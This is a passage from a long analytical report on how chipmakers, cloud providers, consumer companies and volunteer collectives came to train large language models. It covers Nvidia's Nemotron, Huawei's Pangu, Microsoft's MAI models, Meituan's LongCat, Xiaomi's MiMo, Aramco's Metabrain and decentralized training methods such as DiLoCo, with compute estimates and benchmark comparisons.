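Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to a securities filing reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. It gives the models away, so the return has to come from chips. A company that downloads a free model needs accelerators to run it, and Nvidia sells most of them. Google designs its own chips and Anthropic can use Amazon's, so the largest closed laboratories are less dependable customers than the thousands of smaller companies that run free models and don't have those options.

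The extra demand would not have to be large to cover the plan's cost of $5.2 billion a year. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion and a gross margin of about 75%. At that margin, an additional $6.9 billion in annual sales, about 5% of that year's revenue, would pay for the models.

However, a free model brings in money only if it adds to demand for Nvidia's chips. Someone who runs Nemotron instead of Qwen on the same Nvidia chips buys nothing extra. The case for Nvidia's spending is therefore strongest if other free models might lead users to other hardware. The Decoder describes the spending partly as a response to Chinese open-weight models and partly as a way to keep developers on Nvidia's chips. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI, gives the more public-spirited reason that every company and country needs open models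 it can rely on. The two explanations are compatible, since customers who rely on Nvidia's models will probably run them on Nvidia's chips.

Some of Ultra's design fits the commercial explanation well. Nvidia did most of the model's pretraining with 4-bit numbers, in a format that Nvidia's newest chips handle directly. These numbers are half the size of those DeepSeek used for V3. To check how much accuracy was lost, engineers copied the unfinished model at three points and trained each copy on 74 billion more tokens with 16-bit numbers. On average, the copies' prediction error differed from the 4-bit model's by less than 0.4%. The experiment was useful research, and it also gave customers a reason to buy chips that support the format.

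Because Nvidia profits from the whole market, it does not have to build everything itself and can still benefit when it uses a competitor's free model. In October 2026, it released a small model for voice assistants, openly built on Google's Gemma 4 (NVIDIA, 2026). Even for Ultra, Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen models to write or sort some of the training data, including summaries of 5.4 million court cases.

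### Huawei and its own chips

Huawei needed to show that its Ascend accelerators could train a large model. In April 2021 it published PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters trained on 2,048 Ascend processors. US export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, which gives Huawei a protected market if customers trust its chips.

Pangu Ultra followed in April 2025. Huawei trained this 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, using 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Huawei's tests, it was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, whose base model took less than a third as much compute to train. Much of the difference arises because Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token. A month later, Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Training on about 6,000 Ascend chips reached 30% of the hardware's theoretical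 peak, which is within the usual range for Nvidia chips. These reports are good evidence that Ascend chips work for large training runs, but weaker evidence of the models' quality, since Huawei ran the comparisons itself.

A smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, caused a dispute about originality. Within days of Huawei releasing its weights at the end of June 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group had measured, in each layer of both models, how widely the weights that relate tokens to one another vary. It found that the pattern of this variation from the first layer to the last had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

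Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said the team had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. A member of the Pangu team added that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. This is a serious objection, because a test of ancestry has to give low scores to unrelated models. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then accused colleagues of copying in an unsigned post, but the writer's identity remains unconfirmed. The correlation alone does not settle the question, and training records or intermediate copies of the model would be much better evidence.

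Pangu's ranking matters less to Huawei than it would to a company that depends on selling models, and other firms have since trained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Alibaba and Amazon

Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen, the model family now called Qwen, on 11 April 2023. Amazon announced its Titan models two days later. Both companies had grown from online shopping into cloud computing and employed AI researchers, so their cases are unusually similar.

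Alibaba moved faster, releasing its first open-weight Qwen model that August. By June 2024, Qwen2-72B led the ranking of open-weight models run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Early in 2025, less than two years after the first announcement, Qwen2.5-Max reached seventh place on Chatbot Arena, among the best closed models. The Star's *China's top AI players* reported that programmers like Qwen because they can freely customise it, and that the Qwen app had more than 200 million monthly users in January 2026. Nvidia's use of Qwen to prepare training data is a stronger endorsement, because Nvidia is a competitor and had plenty of models to choose from.

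Titan never attracted comparable interest. Amazon made a more serious attempt with the Nova family in December 2024, but in Amazon's own technical report Nova Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions. A second generation, Nova 2, followed a year later. Amazon had meanwhile agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and it sold Claude through its cloud.

The most likely reason Amazon moved more slowly is that it could sell Claude, one of the best models in the world, without building such a model itself. Alibaba couldn't do the same, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. Alibaba probably also benefited from releasing Qwen's weights, since outside programmers tested and adapted each version. But investing in a laboratory does not by itself make a cloud provider slow, since Alibaba bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024 and kept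 improving Qwen.

### What a cloud provider gains

A cloud provider that depends on another company's model has little control over its price. Suppose each use of a laboratory's model is worth *V* to the provider. Its own model is worth *W* and costs *c* to run. The most the provider should then agree to pay the laboratory is:

maximum price = *V* − (*W* − *c*)

If *V* is 10 cents, *W* is 9 cents and *c* is 2 cents, the provider would pay at most 3 cents. Without its own model, it might have to pay up to 10. A model slightly below the frontier can therefore be worth a lot, even if the provider still buys from the laboratory. For difficult work, where customers accept only the best model, *W* is low and the advantage mostly disappears.

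Microsoft owns part of its supplier, OpenAI. That stake may be worth more than $100 billion, so Microsoft loses some of its value as a shareholder when it bargains down OpenAI's prices. But it has good reasons to want independence. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. In July 2026 Microsoft began using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features in its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) also promises customers that if they tune one of the company's models, they will control the result and will not share what it learns with others.

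### Microsoft's slow start

Microsoft published a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, before GPT-3, but then relied on OpenAI for its largest models. Microsoft's own AI unit, Microsoft AI, dates from March 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained*, when Mustafa Suleyman joined from the start-up Inflection with many of his colleagues. Inflection had trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, so Microsoft now had both the chips for very large training runs and people with experience of them.

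The unit's first foundation model made entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, came 17 months later, in August 2025, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft AI Previews Two In-House Models* (2025). Glenn K. Lockwood's *MAI-1* records that Microsoft used about 15,000 H100s for it. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranked the model 13th for text, below models from DeepSeek, which had trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same generation.

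The delay was partly due to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which barred it from pursuing general AI on its own until the two companies lifted the restriction in October 2025. Not all of the chips were available for research, either. A cloud provider has promised most of its accelerators to customers, and it loses rental income when it uses thousands of them for training.

In 2026 the unit released MAI Thinking 1, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* emphasises that the company used no distillation from other developers' models. It reports a score equal to Claude Opus 4.6's on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the rivals' own documentation, so the test conditions may have differed.

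Two of Microsoft's other claims for the model differ between its web pages. In the announcement, Microsoft reports a score of 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam and says human raters preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another page, it reports 95.9% and describes the raters' verdict as parity. The exam has 30 problems, so the scores differ by only a third of a problem, averaged over repeated attempts. The difference between "preferred" and "parity" matters more to a buyer. Microsoft updated the announcement in August, and the two pages may describe different versions of the model.

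### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 40% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic, pretraining used roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about eight times the compute used for MAI Thinking 1 and close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

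Suleyman told employees that the new model was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Business Insider* report, says the comparison relied on private technical information about OpenAI's models. Few other companies could make this comparison, and outsiders cannot check it.

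Suleyman also said that the model needed only a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation, but he did not specify which DeepSeek model. If he meant V4, the claim makes sense only as a statement about efficiency, meaning the compute needed to reach a given level of quality. It cannot refer to total training compute, because even if Microsoft's chips had averaged a tenth of their peak, MAI-Base-2 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than V4's 9.7 × 10²⁴.

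A month later Microsoft published a number that others could compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories report log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reported that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, where a lower score is better. OpenAI's own figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.819 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 44%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. MAI-Base-2's improvement over GPT-4 is slightly larger than GPT-4's over GPT-3.5.

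Suleyman now described the model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than the one made to staff. The result still put Microsoft close to the frontier in pretraining, though it does not show how good the model would be after post-training. In November, Microsoft also released seven smaller models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that one of them, MAI Code 2, has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and that another, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark for less than 2% of the cost per task. These are the company's own figures, but a cheap model just behind the leader would help a cloud provider in negotiations.

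### How much the hardware helped

All the training runs in this table came before MAI-Base-2, and the largest of them did not produce the best models. Most of the compute figures come from the rule of thumb. DeepSeek-V3 is included for comparison.

| Model | Released | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 | 0.27 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
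| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 | 9 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 | 18 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 | 13.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 55 | 20 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-1 (basis of MAI Thinking 1) | 2026 | 35 | 30 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3 came out six months after Nemotron-4 340B and was a much stronger model, though it used less than a fifth of the compute. Nvidia and Huawei both moved to mixture-of-experts designs afterwards, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was far better than its 2024 model despite using less compute. Owning the hardware let these companies train inefficiently at first, but it did not provide the designs and data that later made their models good.

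The arrival of chipmakers and cloud providers was not unexpected. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, it exhaustively reviewed the releases of seven developers known to have enough hardware, including Nvidia and Microsoft. It looked for lesser-known developers mainly through test scores. The search found 33 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, but none from Microsoft, Amazon or Alibaba. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models.

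The timing was much harder to foresee. Microsoft had the chips, the money and an experienced team by the spring of 2024, but it went more than two years without releasing a frontier model. Nvidia's hardware was just as poor a guide, since the company was a leading supplier of AI chips throughout the five years between Megatron-Turing and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The December 2025 paper announcing Ultra was a much better guide, since it came out six months before the model.

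## Case histories: delivery, phone, rocket and oil companies

Meituan delivers restaurant meals, Xiaomi makes phones and cars, SpaceX launches rockets and Aramco produces oil. None of the four began in AI, or in the chips and computing services that AI needs. Each now has its own large language model, though the models differ greatly in quality and in how much outsiders know about them.

### Meituan and LongCat-Flash

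Meituan had about 70% of China's food-delivery market in mid-2025. Its first public move towards large models came in June 2023, when it bought Light Years Beyond, a start-up founded by Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen. *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) puts the price at $234 million in cash plus about $51 million of debt. Meituan released its first notable model, LongCat-Flash, 27 months later, on 1 September 2025. It had probably been using earlier versions before then, since an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025) dates LongCat's use in internal tools and customer service to early 2025.

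LongCat-Flash is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. According to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged without any computation. The router picks 12 of these 768 experts for each token. It can send easy tokens mostly to zero-computation experts and hard tokens mostly to ordinary ones, so the number of active parameters varies from 18.6 billion to 31.3 billion per token and averages 27 billion.

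To keep the experts evenly busy, Meituan adapted the adjustment *bᵢ* from DeepSeek-V3, but made each change proportional to the error instead of a fixed amount:

change in *bᵢ* = *μ* × (target share − actual share)

Here *μ* sets the speed of correction, and the shares are fractions of all the router's choices. On average, 8 of every 12 choices should go to the 512 ordinary experts, so each expert's target share is 8 ÷ (12 × 512), or 0.13%. In a trial with smaller models, the version with zero-computation experts predicted text better than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation.

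LongCat-Flash also uses DeepSeek's method of compressing keys and values. Meituan's engineers contributed more of their own ideas on the hardware side. They rearranged each layer so that chips could calculate while exchanging data, which cut the share of time lost to these exchanges from 25.3% to 8.4%. They also saved some early training by stacking two copies of a smaller 14-layer model to make the 28-layer one.

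Meituan trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. The rule of thumb gives 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Meituan says it runs the finished model on Nvidia H800s, but describes the training hardware only as "tens of thousands of accelerators". If there were 20,000, each averaged about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek got from its H800s. Breakdowns cannot explain the difference, because the cluster was doing useful training 98.5% of the time. The chips were probably much weaker than H800s, or Meituan used them less efficiently.

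Meituan's own tests put LongCat-Flash near the best open-weight models of the time. All the models in this table answered without extended reasoning.

| Test | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service with software tools) | 73.7 | 38.5 | 67.5 | 46.2 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a command line) | 39.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 40.7 |
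| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 60.4 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |

The comparison leaves out GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, and the reasoning modes of the other companies' models. Meituan published a reasoning version later in September. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how the company trained separate expert models for science, coding and tool use, then merged them into one.

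Meituan used simulated tasks to train LongCat-Flash for customer service, so the company's delivery records may not explain the model's high score there. Its engineers had language models list 1,600 imaginary applications in 40 fields, built 80,000 mock tools from them, and generated tasks with invented users. Any AI company could do the same, although Tech Buzz China quotes a Chinese analysis that calls Meituan's data on riders, stock and demand impossible to simulate. Meituan's real business supplied the scenarios for VitaBench, a test that the company wrote itself and on which LongCat-Flash came first.

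### LongCat-2.0 and Owl Alpha

LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan again started from a DeepSeek method. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a small part of the network called the indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, and the model then attends to only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. This saves a lot of computation, but the indexer still has to go through the whole text. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LongCat Sparse Attention* that the indexer took 90% of the time at a million tokens.

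Zan's team at Meituan made two changes for training. They reserved about half of the 2,048 places for the opening tokens and the most recent ones, which a chip can read from memory in a block. They also had pairs of neighbouring layers share one indexer. Sharing alone hurt retrieval, and a trial model found only 70% of the details hidden in texts of 128,000 tokens. The figure rose to 96% when the engineers trained each indexer to serve both its layers. The team says these savings made it possible to train LongCat-2.0 on texts of up to a million tokens with limited compute.

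The chips used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0 drew more attention than the model's design. Park (2026) reported a cluster of more than 50,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators in *Meituan’s LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips*. *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that Meituan had used no Nvidia hardware. Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so Meituan's cluster was at least eight times as large. A model with 48 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 35 trillion training tokens, slightly more tokens than DeepSeek used for V4.

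Developers used Meituan's LongCat-2.0 for two months before the company announced it, without knowing who had made it. It was available as "Owl Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. At its peak it processed about 559 billion tokens a day, according to Park. An unbranded release lets a company see how people use its model when the maker's name cannot influence them. It also means a powerful model can be widely used while outsiders don't know which company, or even which country, is responsible for it.

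Heavy use shows that programmers found Owl Alpha worth its price, but it is weaker evidence of the model's ability than a test score. Meituan reported that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro. In late July, a month after the release, Park noted that this result had not appeared on any public leaderboard, so LongCat-2.0's distance from the frontier is harder to judge than DeepSeek's.

Meituan's main contribution was money. Its total investment in AI was around 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion), according to one report from October 2025. It could also use LongCat immediately in its own apps, including Xiaomei, an assistant that orders meals and books restaurants. To gain expertise, it bought the start-up Light Years Beyond and borrowed heavily from DeepSeek's papers, though it is unclear how much the start-up's staff contributed to LongCat. Like Alibaba, Meituan also invested in rivals,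 and its venture arm reportedly led a funding round of about $2 billion for Moonshot.

### Xiaomi's small models and a hire from DeepSeek

Xiaomi had employed AI researchers since 2016, when it set up a computer vision team. It formed a large-model team in April 2023, and by that August it had more than 3,000 AI staff and could run a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a phone. Its first MiMo models were also small. MiMo-7B, from 2025, had 7 billion parameters, and in June of that year *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin et al., 2025) presented a version that could also interpret images.

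In November 2025 Luo Fuli, one of the main developers of DeepSeek-V2, confirmed that she had joined Xiaomi's MiMo team. Chinese media reported that the company's founder, Lei Jun, had recruited her personally with a pay package of around 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A paper from Xiaomi and Peking University had already listed her as a corresponding author in October.

Xiaomi's next model was far larger. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which implies 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is doubtful that the new hire explains the jump, because Xiaomi published the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) in January, only two months after Luo's announcement. The team wrote that its pretraining recipe largely followed the one for MiMo-7B. The model's low-precision arithmetic came from DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had described it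 in public papers.

The report also contains original research. To save memory, five out of every six layers in MiMo-V2-Flash look back at only the last 128 tokens, and the sixth looks at the whole text. This cuts the cache for long texts almost sixfold, but such a short window usually makes a model worse. Part of the trouble is that the attention a layer pays to different tokens has to add up to 1, even if nothing in the window is relevant. Xiaomi therefore used a correction from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, an extra learned number *s*. If *aⱼ* is the relevance score of token *j*, its weight becomes:

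weight of token *j* = exp(*aⱼ*) ÷ (exp(*s*) + sum of exp(*a*) over the window)

When every token in the window scores far below *s*, all the weights are close to zero and the layer adds almost nothing. Xiaomi's engineers tested the idea by training several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Design | General knowledge (MMLU) | Recall in long texts (MRCR) |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 32.5 |
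| 128-token window, without *s* | 54.9 | – |
| 128-token window, with *s* | 58.3 | 34.4 |
| 512-token window, with *s* | 58.3 | 19.6 |

Unexpectedly, a window four times as long did much worse on long texts. The engineers guess that a very short window separates the layers' roles more clearly, leaving distant connections entirely to the layers with access to the whole text. The experiments show that the team could do its own research on model design and could afford to train several sizeable models to settle one question.

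### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026 an anonymous model called "Hunter Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter. LabIndex's *MiMo-V2-Pro* cites Reuters tests in which the model described itself as Chinese and its knowledge ended in May 2025, like that of DeepSeek's models. Although people could question the model as much as they liked, many concluded that it was DeepSeek V4, from a developer they already knew. DeepSeek did not release V4 until April. A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, Luo revealed that it was an early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro.

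MiMo-V2-Pro, which came less than a year after MiMo-VL, has more than a trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Xiaomi reported that Hunter Alpha had processed over a trillion tokens, and that the finished model ranked eighth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index and second among Chinese models. On ClawEval, which tests how well models carry out tasks as agents, it scored 61.5, compared with 66.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

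Xiaomi then spent heavily to attract users. It promised developers 100 trillion free tokens and had given away nearly 80 trillion by mid-May. During that time, MiMo became the most-used model on OpenRouter. Later in May, Xiaomi cut some prices by up to 99%. MiMo's rank on OpenRouter is therefore better evidence of its low price than of its quality.

The index is a better guide. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported, from Xiaomi's figures, that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 in September 2026, one point above GLM-5.3 and two above Kimi K3, while the best closed models scored 53. These scores cannot be compared with those from June, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61, because the top score could have fallen only if the index had changed. Xiaomi had overtaken most other makers of open-weight models but was still clearly behind the best closed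 models.

Reinforcement learning for the Pro model took less than six days and cost $2.62 million, nearly nine times what DeepSeek reported spending to turn V3 into R1. The two companies may count costs differently, but a difference that large suggests post-training had become much more expensive since early 2025.

Xiaomi can pay to develop its MiMo models. In May 2026 Lei Jun said that the company would invest 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) in AI over three years. Xiaomi can also use the models in its own products. It shipped 165 million phones and delivered 411,000 electric cars in 2025, and more than a billion other devices connect to its platform. Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, said that the company needed its own foundation model to control how its products work. MiMo could serve that purpose without earning money itself, and Xiaomi has not disclosed whether it earns any.

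In September Xiaomi promoted Luo, reportedly to its highest rank, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026). Luo said the same month that the next generation, MiMo-V3, would have a new architecture meant to make long texts cheaper to process, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026).

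### xAI and SpaceX

xAI took the opposite route to DeepSeek and used far more compute than its rivals. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre. By the company's account, the first 100,000 accelerators were running 122 days after work began. Large data centres usually take years.

That speed largely determined when xAI could catch up. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that training took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok-2, from August 2024, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, from February 2025. Even with Epoch's lower figure of 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, training compute rose almost twelvefold in six months. At 40% of their theoretical peak, 100,000 H100-class chips would take about 100 days to perform the lower number of operations, while the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would take more than 13 years.

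Musk's other companies had experience building factories quickly, and his record helped xAI raise billions of dollars from investors. The social network X provided posts for training and a ready audience for Grok. xAI lacked only knowledge of language models, so it had to hire people from other laboratories.

xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026, a year after Grok-3's release, so Grok-3 was not developed by a rocket company. xAI counts as a newcomer only because of the resources Musk brought to it. By mid-2025 it was no longer a newcomer, as Epoch AI included it among the seven developers whose releases Epoch AI checked exhaustively.

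### Aramco's Metabrain

Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, may have carried out one of the largest training runs of its time with hardly anyone noticing. It announced Metabrain at a technology conference in Riyadh in March 2024. AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) gave the model 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion "data points" from the company's 90-year history. If a data point is a token, the rule of thumb gives:

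6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch labels low-precision. It is about half the figure for GPT-4 and more than three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Few companies could have written 7 trillion tokens of text in 90 years, and sensor readings from oil wells would not count as text. Middle East AI News' *Aramco training over 6000 AI developers* (2025) more plausibly describes the data as 7 trillion tokens of public and internal material. If Metabrain is a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate could be several times too high.

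Later accounts describe a smaller model in everyday use. Ismail (2025), in *Aramco develops AI model to redefine the future of energy*, reported that it had seven billion parameters. Aramco said 70 billion in a speech quoted in Oil Review Middle East's *How Aramco is driving AI on an industrial scale*, so the lower number may be an error. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under 10²⁵. Aramco had planned a trillion-parameter version from the start but was still developing it a year after the launch.

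Almost nothing is known about how capable Metabrain is. Aramco built it for its own staff, and there seem to be no public benchmark scores. Aramco's American subsidiary paid for a language model for the oil and gas industry, and JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that the developers started from Meta's Llama 3.3. This suggests only weakly that Metabrain was not clearly better, because the developers planned to donate the result to the society, and a freely available model suited that purpose.

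Aramco had money, technical records, its own supercomputers and several clusters of Nvidia chips. These were enough for a large training run, if the announced figures are right. But Aramco has not produced a model that anyone outside the company can compare with the frontier, so Metabrain counts as a large training run, but Aramco is not yet among the newcomers that came close to the best models.

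### Other consumer companies

Several more Chinese consumer companies have started training and releasing models, including Xiaohongshu, a social network known for shopping and travel advice, and Bilibili, a video site. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) groups them with Xiaomi and Meituan and attributes their entry to DeepSeek's success. Once open models offered strong reasoning cheaply, companies with users and specialised data could build models for their own businesses without depending on an outside supplier's prices.

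Part of that explanation fits Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Tencent put DeepSeek's models into its main products soon after R1 came out, tested them internally on a large scale, and from May 2025 released more models of its own, mostly for images, video and 3D. But the explanation is less convincing for Xiaomi and Meituan, which had decided to build large models a year and a half before R1. Xiaomi formed its large-model team and Meituan bought Light Years Beyond in the spring and early summer of 2023, before DeepSeek had released anything. DeepSeek's published methods did make the two companies' later models cheaper and probably better.

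## Case histories: volunteer collectives and state institutes

Volunteer collectives and state institutes depend on donors and governments for funding, whereas Meituan and Xiaomi pay for their models with money from their other businesses. Many of these collectives and institutes publish their data and code as well as their weights. Several built one of the best open-weight models of their day, but only Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B arguably came close to the best models overall.

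### EleutherAI and BigScience

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group of programmers who wanted an open version of GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to that model but kept the weights private. The group needed training data first, so it assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and let anyone download it. In June 2021 members released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on chips Google lent them. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, which was released in February 2022.

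Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that, as far as they knew, their model was the largest dense model with public weights. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. GPT-NeoX-20B improved far more than GPT-3 models of similar size when given five solved examples before each test question. EleutherAI trained it on 472 billion tokens, which implies 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of what OpenAI used for the full GPT-3. EleutherAI led in open models for a while, but it never caught up with GPT-3, the closed model it had set out to copy.

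Hugging Face organised BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers whose model BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. According to *BLOOM* (2022), training took three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. The model was trained on 366 billion tokens, which at 6 FLOP per parameter per token is an estimated 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter more than GPT-3.

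BLOOM was still a weaker model than that figure suggests. BigScience divided its training text among 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so BLOOM was trained on much less English than GPT-3. BigScience was also unlucky to start its run in March 2022, the month DeepMind published its Chinchilla result, which favoured smaller models and more text. BLOOM had two training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A company could have restarted with a smaller model, but BigScience had one allocation of time on one machine. Eight months after BLOOM's release, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used more than 50 times as much compute.

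### How training works across distant machines

EleutherAI and BigScience each needed a donor with a large machine. Several newer groups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, try to combine many smaller machines over the internet instead.

The main obstacle is the traffic between machines. In a data centre, the chips exchange their parameter changes after every batch of text. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days at that speed for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

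The usual remedy comes from DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every participant starts with the same parameters, *θ*, and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text. It ends up with slightly different parameters, *θᵣ*, and sends the others only the difference:

*Δᵣ* = *θ* − *θᵣ*

All the participants then average the differences they receive and apply the average to the shared model, where *α* sets the size of the change and *R* is the number of participants:

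new *θ* = *θ* − *α* × (*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δ*_R) ÷ *R*

DiLoCo found that participants could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model drift apart in more directions. Going from one participant to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

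Compressing the differences saves much more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used 30 local steps between exchanges and a compression method called SparseLoCo, which divides the numbers in each difference into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits a number would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Together with the 30 local steps, this cuts traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with sending everything after every step. Each participant also keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next difference, so small changes eventually get through.

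An open network must also handle participants who cheat or make mistakes. In the Covenant run, a checking program applied a participant's update to the model and measured how much better the model predicted a sample of text. It gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more on random text than on their assigned text, a likely sign of copying. It then chose up to 20 updates for each round.

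### The largest internet run

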